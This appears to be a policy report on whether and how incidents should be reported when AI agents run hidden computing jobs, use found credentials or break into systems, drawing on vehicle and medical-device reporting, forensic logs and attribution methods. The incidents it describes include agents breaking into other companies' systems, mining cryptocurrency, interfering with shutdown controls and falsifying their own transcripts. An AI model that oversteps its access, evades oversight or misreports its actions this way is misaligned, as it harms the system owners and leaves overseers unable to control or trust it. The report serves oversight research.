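| OpenAI's undertaking to Australia | None | To be worked out with Australia | What AI systems do on networks, including by accident |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | The AI Office | Serious incidents |

Only the Code has a deadline, a named recipient and a threshold, and it has them because it spells out an existing legal duty. This weakens the argument that companies would produce precise rules if governments left them alone, since companies agreed to these rules after lawmakers had required them to report something.

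In case A, where an agent runs a $2,400 job on its deployer's cloud account, these promises do very little, because they come from developers and a developer would probably never learn of the job. The agent also entered the account as its deployer intended, so only the purpose of the job was unintended.

Case B fits the accord's wording well, because an agent that uses a key it happened to find has accessed a system in an unintended way. If the developer knew, its internal team would have to deal with the problem, and the board committee might read about it. The US government might also receive a warning once Michael's system exists. But whether the owner of the machines was told would depend on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI's record is mixed. It notified Hugging Face and Services Australia but, according to the researchers who traced the RubyGems attack, not RubyGems.

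For case C, the accord goes further than the EU AI Act in one respect, because it expressly covers training, which the Act probably exempts as research. A developer that keeps its promise should therefore be watching for a hidden job on its own cluster. But if the agent had permission to start jobs there, only the general commitment to monitor alignment would apply, and the company would report nothing to outsiders.

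### Criticism and the companies' answers

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026 to argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). The organisations say that AI companies have not been "fully transparent" about cases in which unreleased models escaped control. They describe recent transparency commitments as a step forward, but say these go only as far as the companies allow. They ask for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and want states to remain free to add their own rules.

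The accord came 13 days after the letter and partly meets the demand for audits. Each company will now have an outside auditor, but the company chooses the auditor, and the findings go to its board. The letter does not specifically ask for a duty to report incidents. Mandatory audits could partly serve the same purpose if auditors could search a company's logs for incidents it had missed or not disclosed.

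A second complaint is that the public cannot check promises that are kept confidential. The White House has not released its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump on 9 September to publish it. The accord, by contrast, is public, so outsiders can see whether a company announces a timetable by the end of December, though they will find it harder to tell whether the board hears about every problem. The Federal Trade Commission can also enforce public promises.

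OpenAI has conceded much of the criticism, telling the Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Its main explanations are the lack of an agreed standard and its wish to finish investigating first. The lack of a standard helps explain why it did not make the wiki incident public, which was strange and did little damage, but it is a weaker excuse for the Medicare breach. Security researchers routinely tell website owners about flaws they find, and OpenAI could have done the same without a new standard for misalignment.

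The Australian government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to Information Age, the breach has strengthened the government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. This would be a change from its 2025 plan to rely on existing laws.

### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree on disclosure. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

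G20 agreements are normally political commitments, not treaties. Such a compact would put pressure on governments but would not bind any company, and an owner of affected machines could not enforce it in court. Each government would still have to pass a law or persuade its companies to cooperate. Britain may not legislate first. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

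The compact could still fill a gap in national laws. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, for example, would not require the US Commerce Department to tell Australia about an incident like the Medicare breach. Governments could promise to pass on reports of such incidents within a few days. That would help in case B if the agent's developer and the owner of the machines were in different countries and the receiving government told the owner. It would make no difference in case A or C, where no other country is involved.

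An arrangement like this depends heavily on the United States, where most of the developers in the recorded cases are based. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US will stick to self-regulation for now. Under the accord alone, the US government would have few incident reports to share, because the companies send them to their own boards. Michael's reporting system could supply some, if companies use it and the government is willing to pass the reports on.

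## Would a lower threshold bring early warning or noise?

The views described so far differ most on how much must go wrong before a company has to report. Defenders of a high threshold like California's predict that a lower one would flood officials with trivial reports. Defenders of a behaviour-based trigger like the one in Moran's bill predict that reports of small oversteps would reveal a pattern before anybody got hurt. Both could be right, since a regulator might miss a useful warning among thousands of trivial reports. None of the AI laws in force has a threshold low enough to test this, but American regulators have collected reports of minor events involving automated vehicles since 2021, and reports on medical devices since at least 1984.

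### Automated vehicles

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ordered specific companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems do all the driving, as in a robotaxi. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human watches the road. The original threshold for automated driving was very low. Companies had to report any crash that caused any damage, whoever was at fault.

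NHTSA raised that threshold in June 2025. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. For automated cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed. Companies report less serious crashes of automated cars monthly, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car hit the other vehicle. The change therefore mainly ended reporting of minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one.

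Data from before the change support the prediction of noise. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined the reports that companies filed on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records described only 977 incidents. The researchers read the narratives and set aside 241 incidents, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or the event was not really a crash. They judged that 22 per cent of the remaining 736, or about 160, were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. They also concluded that reading narratives by hand would be unsustainable as fleets grow.

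Much of this noise came from the order's design and would have occurred at a higher threshold too. Repeat reports and updates made up 42 per cent of the records. General Motors, for example, had to file a second report on every incident involving Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. The carmakers' association Auto Innovators (2021) warned of this at the start and forecast at least 6,800 reports a year on 3,400 driver-assistance crashes. Since 2025, a report from one company has usually been enough. A rule for agents could produce the same duplication if the developer, the deployer and the cloud provider all had to report the same job.

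The low threshold also helped to reveal a defect before it injured anyone. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo, based partly on collisions with gates and chains that it had reported under the order. According to Carrier Management (2025), Waymo knew of 16 collisions with such barriers between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused an injury, and it recalled 1,212 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* traces the collisions to how the software detected or responded to barriers. It is less clear how much the reports achieved, because all the affected cars already had the corrected software when Waymo filed the recall, and the company might have fixed the fault without an investigation.

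Companies would still have to report those collisions today, because the automated car hit an object. NHTSA's filter depends partly on what the car did, so it removed many trivial reports but kept the kind that exposed this fault. A threshold based only on cost might have removed both. For agents, this suggests filtering by conduct, such as whose machines the agent used, before cost.

#### What the 2025 change gained and lost

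The clearest gain from a higher threshold is less paperwork. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that about 110 companies will file 9,574 reports a year, including updates. At roughly two hours each, these will take 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version. Only part of this drop comes from the higher threshold, because NHTSA also ended duplicate and empty reports and revised its estimates. After reading thousands of reports, the agency believes that those about minor "fender bender" incidents are less likely to contain anything it can act on.

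State officials think the reports lost under the new threshold probably had some value. AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) argues that a car that fails to avoid a foreseeable collision may have a defect even if another driver caused the crash. It calls patterns of minor failures potential "leading indicators of systemic defects". The comments give no example of a defect hidden by the new threshold, though one would be hard to find without the missing reports.

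Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its overall rate of minor crashes with that of human drivers, because the order now covers some kinds of minor crash more fully than others and no data on human drivers match that coverage. The change does not affect its comparisons of injuries and airbag deployments. Waymo accepts that the new rule may be suitable for finding defects.

#### Dangerous behaviour without a crash

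Every version of the order requires reports only for crashes, and this leaves a larger gap than the $1,000 threshold does. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, close to children getting off. It hit nothing, so the order did not require a report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation because of a media report, and that it thought similar earlier incidents were likely. By December Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

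This is good evidence that a trigger based on harm can miss dangerous behaviour. NHTSA still declined in 2026 to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to companies' burden. It also uses complaints and news reports to decide what to investigate. That approach is reasonable for cars because people on the street can see a robotaxi pass a school bus, but no bystander can see a hidden job on a computing cluster.

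Reports of more serious crashes also lead to investigations. One report led NHTSA to open *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an inquiry into a crash that caused minor injuries. Others led it to open *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covered about 2.4 million Teslas. Reports made under a high threshold can therefore warn of later and larger harm, although in the Waymo case the report came after a child had been hurt.

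### Medical devices

Defenders of high thresholds fear a flood of reports, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had one. Medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could injure someone. FDA's *MDR Data Files* puts the total at more than two million reports a year. MedDeviceGuide's own count of the records rose from 1.57 million in 2020 to 2.89 million in 2025, or about 7,900 a day.

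Even so, the record is incomplete and often late. An old trade article, The Gray Sheet's *MDRs Hit All-Time High, But FDA Still Says Adverse Events Are Underreported*, reports that the FDA's device centre once worried that events were "grossly underreported" in a year of record filings. The best recent evidence is a 2025 study in *The BMJ* of some 4.4 million reports (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025). Manufacturers failed to submit more than 1.2 million of them within the 30-day limit, and filed over 400,000 more than six months after learning of the event, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

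Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8 per cent of the late reports, according to an account of the study by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld information or had needed time to verify it. NHTSA has had a similar problem with a much smaller scheme. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency told Tesla that it had identified numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. A lower threshold would be of little use for early warning if reports arrived six months late.

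Duplicates are harder to measure here. Greenlight Guru's *Is the MAUDE Database Broken?*, a podcast page from a software vendor, describes the FDA's database as full of duplicates and vague entries but gives no count. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate how often events occur. The figures above count reports and delays, not the defects that the reports helped to find, so they are much better evidence about whether a lower threshold brings noise than about whether it brings early warning.

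### How far agents resemble cars and devices

Robotaxis are a fairly close match for case C, in which a developer's agent runs a hidden job on the developer's own cluster, because one company builds the system, operates it and records what it does. Driver assistance and medical devices are closer to cases A and B, because someone other than the maker uses the product. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a carmaker may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts it. It also warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes because it detects more of them. Under a similar rule for agents, a developer's agents could look worse than others because the developer monitors them more closely.

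Agents built on the same model may all have the same fault, just as cars with the same software may. A few reports from different places can therefore point to one cause, which helps with early warning.

But a crash is much easier to recognise than an overstep. NHTSA chose a broad and objective definition of "crash" so that companies would have few judgement calls to make. An agent's use of a password that nobody gave it is nearly as easy to recognise. An attempt to "evade oversight" is harder to identify, so companies would probably report it inconsistently.

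The greatest difference is the number of actions. The company with 30,000 agents in the earlier example would file nearly 11,000 reports a year, more than NHTSA expects from 110 companies combined. At two hours each, the reports would take about 22,000 hours, the work of about eleven full-time employees. A frontier developer could employ that many people, but a regulator's staff could not read every report if several developers each filed as many. The example's rate of oversteps is invented, and the true rate could be far higher or lower.

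Software could sort the reports, though it makes mistakes. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses AI to explain why it lists each event. Its entry *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* accurately summarizes the case of ROME, the model that mined cryptocurrency during training, but the explanation below the summary discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, AI-powered toys and other unrelated matters. A regulator that relied on such explanations could easily miss a pattern.

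### What the public collections of AI incidents hold

The best-known collections of AI incidents depend heavily on the press. Croxton and colleagues judged in 2024 that the media reports behind the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database probably covered a small fraction of all incidents. According to Globaïa, the monitor has more than 14,000 entries and the database more than 5,000. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues describe the incidents they catalogue as "harm events" in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, so a case in which an agent harmed nobody would not naturally belong in the database.

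Journalists also report more on products that people already use. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to classify the database's incidents and found that only 2 per cent happened before deployment. Yet most of the well-documented cases of agents acting without notice happened in training or testing, where journalists can learn little unless a company or an outside researcher tells them.

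Incident collections that cover only AI agents vary enormously in size. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database recorded 30 incidents from 2022 to early October 2026, including unauthorised deletions, break-ins, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. Mawson also notes that OpenAI alone had disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. These could count as 53 incidents or as one, depending on how an incident is defined.

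At the other extreme, the online index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has more than 7,000 entries because it covers publicly disclosed security incidents for generative AI as well as agents. Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry falls between the two extremes, with 487 records.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* comes closer to counting agents that misbehaved without anyone trying to make them. METR left out tests designed to elicit misconduct, graded each incident for severity and added incidents from its own evaluations. It took 21 incidents from the system cards Anthropic publishes about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that took part in a METR assessment in February and March 2026 shared two more anonymously. Anthropic probably accounts for more incidents because it publishes more. METR could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies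 had not reported or noticed, and its assessment took place before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

| Collection | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 14,000 entries | Incidents and hazards involving any AI, mostly from news reports |
| *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* | Over 7,000 entries | Disclosed security incidents involving generative AI or agents |
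| AI Incident Database | Over 5,000 entries | Harm events involving any AI |
| The Agent Incident Registry | 487 records | Public records of agent-related events, including demonstrations |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 incidents | Incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022 |
| METR's list | 26 incidents, plus those from its own tests | Agents' misconduct that nobody had set out to elicit |

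These totals cannot show how often agents exceed their instructions, because nobody has published how many tasks agents completed without doing so. They are also poor evidence on early warning, which requires tracing minor events and a later serious one to the same cause. The Hugging Face attack is the best example, because an OpenAI team had seen warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. But the link is obvious only in hindsight, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar observations led to nothing.

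### Incident or hazard

The OECD separates an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, from a hazard, in which it could plausibly lead to harm. A reporting rule could use this distinction to collect warnings without treating them as damage. Croxton and colleagues proposed accepting both incidents and hazards in their voluntary hub.

The distinction is easy to apply to a disaster. In OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent misinterpreted a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a company that runs a rental management platform. The monitor's explanation is based on direct harm to the company and its customers. A $2,400 computing job is harder to classify. The OECD's list of harms includes harm to property but sets no minimum, so the classification depends on whether a small financial loss counts.

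| | If any financial loss counts as harm to property | If a small loss does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Case A (the deployer's cloud account) | Incident | Probably neither |
| Case B (another company's machines) | Incident | Hazard, because the same access could have caused serious disruption |
| Case C (the developer's own cluster) | Incident | Hazard if the agent got past a control, otherwise probably neither |

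The monitor lists ROME's harm as "Economic/Property", which fits the broader reading, but the explanation is muddled, so the entry is a weak precedent. The narrower reading seems more useful for early warning because it separates case B from case A by what the agent did, even though the two jobs cost the same. In practice, the monitor would include any of the three cases only if somebody wrote about it.

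### A trial with published counts

On present evidence, a lower threshold would certainly bring noise, though better design could remove much of it. The case for early warning is plausible but rests on a few examples. A one-year trial could provide better evidence on both. A regulator could require the largest developers to send a short report whenever an agent used a credential or machine that nobody had given it, and a monthly total of less serious oversteps. NHTSA's five-day and monthly deadlines are one model. The FDA accepted summary reports on some devices from 1999 to April 2019.

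To test whether a lower threshold brings noise, the regulator would publish how many reports it received, how many separate events they described, how long they took to read and how many led it to act. It would also need the total amount of agent activity, because report counts are hard to compare without it, as NHTSA's crash counts are without mileage figures. Independent checks of a sample of logs could estimate how much companies had missed. The threshold should stay fixed throughout, because results from before and after a change would not be comparable, as happened with Waymo's.

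To test whether a lower threshold gives early warning, researchers would need to look for earlier reports with the same cause as each serious incident, and count the minor reports that no serious incident followed. Both sides should state beforehand what result would change their minds. If most serious incidents had no such earlier report, the case for a low threshold would be much weaker. Reading the extra reports would be easier to justify if several incidents had one that officials could have found in time.

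Croxton and colleagues estimated that their hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year, which gives a rough idea of the expense. New York's new AI office might be able to run such a trial under its power to consider further reporting requirements. A year should be long enough to measure the noise, but it may produce too few serious incidents to show whether minor ones give warning of them.

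## Can hidden use of compute be noticed and traced to an agent?

Under most of the reporting deadlines described so far, a company has to report a hidden job only if it discovers the job, so regulators can't count the ones nobody notices. Companies can usually find hidden jobs because computing jobs leave several records. But different companies often hold those records, and most identify an account, not the person or program that used it.

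### The records a job leaves

In the three invented cases, an agent runs a job on 16 processors for 50 hours. The first trace appears in the agent's own log, when the model produces the command that starts the job. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the traces left by OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, by comparing copies of a computer's disk before and after each action. They found that its session transcripts record each command with its result and the time. The transcripts also record the cost of calls to the model, but they would not include the $2,400 price of the processors.

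The agent presents a credential to reach the machines. The cloud platform or cluster normally records which credential it received, when, and from what internet address. If the agent used an engineer's credential, the log entry identifies the engineer.

A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, finds 16 free processors for the job. The scheduler's log entry typically gives the account, the number of processors, and the start and end times, which is enough to calculate that the job used 800 processor-hours. It also gives the job's name, but the submitter chooses it, so an agent could call a simulation "nightly tests". On a rented cloud account, the provider's activity log serves much the same purpose.

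While the job runs, network equipment may record the addresses it contacts and how much data it sends. A firewall flagged ROME's mining this way. A calculation that never contacts another machine leaves almost no network records. The bill arrives last, often weeks later, and only if somebody rents the machines.

| Record | Case A (the deployer's cloud account) | Case B (another company's machines) | Case C (the developer's own cluster) |
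|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own log | Deployer | Deployer | Developer |
| Log of calls to the model | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Credential record | Deployer and cloud provider | Owner of the machines | Developer |
| Scheduler entry or cloud activity log | Deployer and cloud provider | Owner of the machines | Developer |
| Network traffic | Deployer and cloud provider | Owner, with the deployer holding its own side | Developer |
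| Bill | Deployer and cloud provider | Owner, if it rents the machines | None |

The second row applies when the developer hosts the model. Another company may host it instead, or the deployer may run an open model on its own machines.

In case A, the deployer can get almost everything it needs. In case B, the owner can prove that the job ran and the deployer can prove that its agent started it, but they may not know about each other. In case C, the developer has all the records, and nobody outside the company has any.

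### How visible $2,400 is

Suppose one company's cloud bill is normally $10,000 a month and another's is $5 million. The job runs for 50 hours at $48 an hour, so it costs each company $2,400.

| | $10,000 a month | $5 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| Addition to the monthly bill | 24 per cent | 0.048 per cent |
| Normal spending per hour | $13.70 | $6,849 |
| Spending per hour during the job | $61.70 | $6,897 |
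| Rise while the job runs | 350 per cent | 0.7 per cent |

If both bills usually vary by 5 per cent from month to month, the job's cost is nearly five times the normal variation at the small company and about a hundredth of it at the large one. An alert for a 10 per cent rise in monthly spending would catch the job at the small company, but 208 such jobs in the same month would not set it off at the large one.

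The large company can make the job easier to notice by dividing its bill among projects. If it has 500 projects that each spend $10,000 a month, the manager of one project could notice the job as easily as the small company could. This works only if somebody reads the project's figures and the agent doesn't spread the job across several projects.

A developer in case C has no bill to divide. On a cluster of 10,000 processors, 800 processor-hours are about 0.01 per cent of a month's capacity. That would barely change the total, so someone would have to look at the job itself.

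An investigator who waits for the bill can also lose other evidence. OpenClaw's runtime logs, which record events such as the start and end of each command, are set to last only 24 hours, less than half the length of the job. Its session transcripts last longer. According to Gruber and Hilgert, when a user deletes a session, the software renames the transcript instead of erasing it, so an investigator may still be able to read it.

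### Telling an agent's act from a mistake, an attack or an order

An unexplained job could come from a faulty setting, an outside attacker, a person's instruction or the agent's own initiative. An investigator who can read the agent's log can often tell which.

A faulty setting tends to produce a job that repeats on a timer or begins soon after someone changes the settings. OpenClaw keeps its scheduled tasks, their run history and older copies of its settings in separate files, so an investigator can check whether a timer started the agent and roughly when the settings changed.

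An attacker with a stolen key would often connect from an unfamiliar address, and the agent's log would contain no matching command. But a missing entry is not conclusive, since Gruber and Hilgert treat a command that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. An attacker can also control the agent by planting instructions on a web page that it reads. The log should then contain the command and, somewhere before it, the planted text.

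Very fast activity does not rule out a human attacker, because attackers use agents too. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets.

To find out whether a person ordered the job, the investigator traces the command back to the message that led to it. Gruber and Hilgert would class the act as directly instructed, as the agent's interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, as started by the agent itself, or as indeterminate. If a deployer had written "make the tests faster" and the agent rented 16 processors to compare solutions, the rental would probably count as an interpretation, though people could reasonably disagree about whether the deployer had asked for it.

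When OpenClaw's main agent hands part of a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript can label the instruction "user", the same role it gives a human's messages. An investigator who read only that transcript could blame a person for the main agent's decision.

Outsiders are in a much weaker position. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that wherever people can instruct agents privately, an observer cannot tell whether an agent acted on its own. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where any post an agent might write unprompted could also have come from someone's private instructions. The paper allows an exception when an agent responds to an event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, though a person could have left a standing instruction beforehand.

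The same reasoning applies to the owner in case B. The owner can establish that someone used its machines without permission, but this counts as covert resource use only if the operator did not ask for the job, and only the operator's records can show that.

### Tracing a stranger's agent

The owner in case B first has to find out whose agent it was. Chocron and colleagues say this is hard because the affected company sees addresses and traffic, while the company hosting the model keeps logs linked to customer accounts but cannot see what the agent does elsewhere. In the July attack, for example, Hugging Face had no standard way to tell from the traffic that OpenAI was the source.

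Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations can trace individual incidents. Their concern is the number of incidents, since each one needs its own inquiry across several companies. They propose a shortcut with four steps:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body places a distinctive marker, called a canary, in something the agent is about to read. It could be an invented reference code in a support message.
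3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to companies that host models.
4. Each company searches its logs for the marker and identifies the account that received it.

In tests with real agents, exact codes gave near-perfect detection when the operator was not trying to avoid detection. An operator who expected a search could filter out or reword odd codes before they reached the model. To detect such operators, the paper uses markers made from content the agent needs for its task, such as an unusual combination of subject and page layout. Removing these markers also makes the agent worse at its task.

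The method would work for the owner in case B only if the owner noticed the job in time. The owner could then, for example, put a code in the job's output file before the agent collected the results. If the owner learned of the job from a bill three weeks later, the agent would have nothing left to read. The method also doesn't work on models that operators run themselves, and it requires hosting companies to keep their logs and answer requests honestly. No law described so far requires them to take part.

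### What an agent's explanation is worth

An agent's log may contain the model's written reasoning, which can appear to admit the hidden use and explain it. If the agent wrote that it needed more processors to finish a test, an investigator has a useful lead to check against other records. If the scheduler's records show that the job using those processors started after the test had finished, the explanation is probably wrong.

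Gruber and Hilgert give several reasons for caution. The log can contain only what the model's provider chose to send. They found that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return only summaries of the reasoning, although Gruber and Hilgert thought the summaries from one Gemini model were insightful and comprehensive. OpenClaw also does not store the exact text the model saw when it acted. An investigator cannot settle the matter by running the agent again, because the same input may lead to different actions.

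Agents can also falsify their own transcripts, as some did during the Hugging Face attack, so the log may need checking against records the agent could not edit.

Researchers are also developing ways to explain an agent's action without relying on the agent's own account. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) describes a method that searches an agent's history for the passages behind an action. The investigator asks a question, such as which policy the action rested on or where one of its settings came from. For a hidden job, the investigator could ask where the agent got a setting such as the number 16. But a substitute model proposes the relevant passages, and the paper does not claim that the method's scores measure what the acting model relied on. The method can narrow a search through a long log, but a person still has to decide whether the passage explains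 the job.

### Legal duties to keep records

The EU AI Act has the most detailed logging duties. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Logs kept that long would still be available when a monthly bill arrived, and would have covered the gap of nearly two months before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, if the duties had applied to that agent.

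The EU's record-keeping duties for high-risk AI systems cover very few of the agents that are likely to run hidden jobs, because general coding agents are not normally high-risk. The EU has also postponed the duties until December 2027 at the earliest. A provider could also comply without recording every processor-hour, because the duties concern events relevant to risk and to monitoring the system.

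The technical details are also unfinished. According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard on logging was a working document in January 2026, and the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. A report by The Future Society, which they cite, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. An investigator could use that inventory to decide where to look, whether or not the agent is legally classed as high-risk.

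The United States appears to have no general equivalent, but some sectors have rules that require logs. Federal health privacy rules, for instance, require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. If the machines in case B belonged to a hospital and held such data, the hospital might have better records than another owner would. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to preserve records that investigators need, but Congress has not passed it.

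### Cloud providers and their customers

A cloud provider sees how much compute each customer uses, so a government could ask it to verify its customers' identities or report unusual use. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers (text reproduced by Justia, 2024). Blank Rome's *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* compares this to the checks that banks make. The proposal would also have let the department restrict certain foreign customers' access, and required providers to report foreign persons they knew were training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

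The proposal does not appear to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026 does not list it among the export bureau's three most important planned rules, though this does not prove that the department has dropped it. Part of the proposal's legal basis remains, because the government renewed the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026).

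A newer rule, in force since 19 November 2026, controls remote access to advanced chips. American export rules previously did not restrict most cloud computing, a position that the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces to an official opinion of 2009. The new rule requires a company to have a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

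Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-control measure of computing power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. The 16 processors in the invented cases are about 2 per cent of that. The threshold also concerns the customer's location and total access, so the rule would give a provider no reason to ask whether anyone had requested a particular job.

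Identifying customers would help little in the three invented cases. The provider in case A already knows its customer, the deployer, and sees an ordinary paid job. If the owner in case B rents its machines from a cloud provider, a check would identify the owner, which is the victim. Case C involves no cloud provider. Identity checks would be more useful if an agent opened its own cloud account under a false name, but the 2024 proposal would have focused on foreign customers.

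A duty to report unusual use would address the problem more directly. But a provider has no obvious way to know what is unusual for someone else's business. A company may rent 16 processors for 50 hours to meet a deadline. The provider could more easily alert the customer and let the customer decide whether the use is unusual. In case B, the alert would at least reach the owner while the job was running.

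### Agent identifiers and activity logs

Hidden compute use is hard to attribute partly because some agents share accounts with people. A deployer can reduce this problem by giving each agent its own credential, so that the cloud activity log records the agent's name instead of an engineer's. In case A, this could show within minutes which agent started the job. It would not help the owner in case B, because the agent used someone else's key.

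A more ambitious idea is an agent identifier, a label that an agent would present to every outside system and that could be traced to its operator. Many of the agents on the German wiki happened to do something similar through the names they chose. Because the identifier would already be in the records of the system's owner, it would work even if the owner discovered the job weeks later, when a canary could not.

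However, an agent using a found key might not attach its label. Systems could refuse unlabelled connections, but they would then have to distinguish agents from people and ordinary software. Chocron and colleagues designed their method to avoid registering every agent in advance or making operators reveal themselves continuously. Continuous disclosure would reasonably concern a company that does not want every website its agent visits to know what the company is researching. A label that only an authorised body could link to an operator would reduce the loss of privacy, though someone would have to run the register.

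Gruber and Hilgert offer a plan for which activity logs to keep, sorting an agent's traces into five groups: reasoning, configuration, memory, communications and actions. They checked the scheme against published lists of traces from two related AI systems and released a tool that extracts OpenClaw's records automatically. For hidden compute use, the most important entries are the commands, the credentials the agent could reach and the instructions it had received. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in the user's home directory, where an agent with permission to edit files might be able to change them. A deployer that wanted reliable evidence would copy the transcripts somewhere the agent could not reach.

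Outsiders can tell little from published documents about how well companies do this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which examined 30 agents, found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations. Some developers may keep thorough logs without describing them publicly, but a deployer choosing between two agents would have to ask each seller what its product records and for how long.

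## Who should report, who should be told, and how may the report be used?

Deployers are often better placed than developers to notice a hidden job, because a deployed agent usually works inside the deployer's systems, which also hold its log and credentials. But California, New York and Illinois put their reporting duties on developers, as do Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the main bills in Congress. The EU also puts a duty on deployers, but only for high-risk systems and, in practice, not before December 2027.

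### Developers, deployers or both

Developers are convenient to regulate because there are few of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI. A developer can also correct a model for every customer at once and recognise the same fault at several unconnected companies. These are good reasons to make a developer report what it knows, but in cases A and B it may not know what happened.

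The argument for including deployers starts from the fact that an agent combines tools, data sources and helper agents while it runs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the conditions behind an incident may therefore never have existed when the developer tested the model. The paper draws on 23 experts and mainly concerns attacks on agents, but the point applies equally to an agent that misbehaves without being attacked.

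Automated monitoring is not enough on its own. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. That figure covers all kinds of service incidents, so it may not hold for hidden computing jobs.

When someone else runs a developer's model, the developer may not learn what the model did until months later. Google did not learn of Gemini's May 2026 break-ins until the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). A reporting duty on Google alone could not have produced a report before then.

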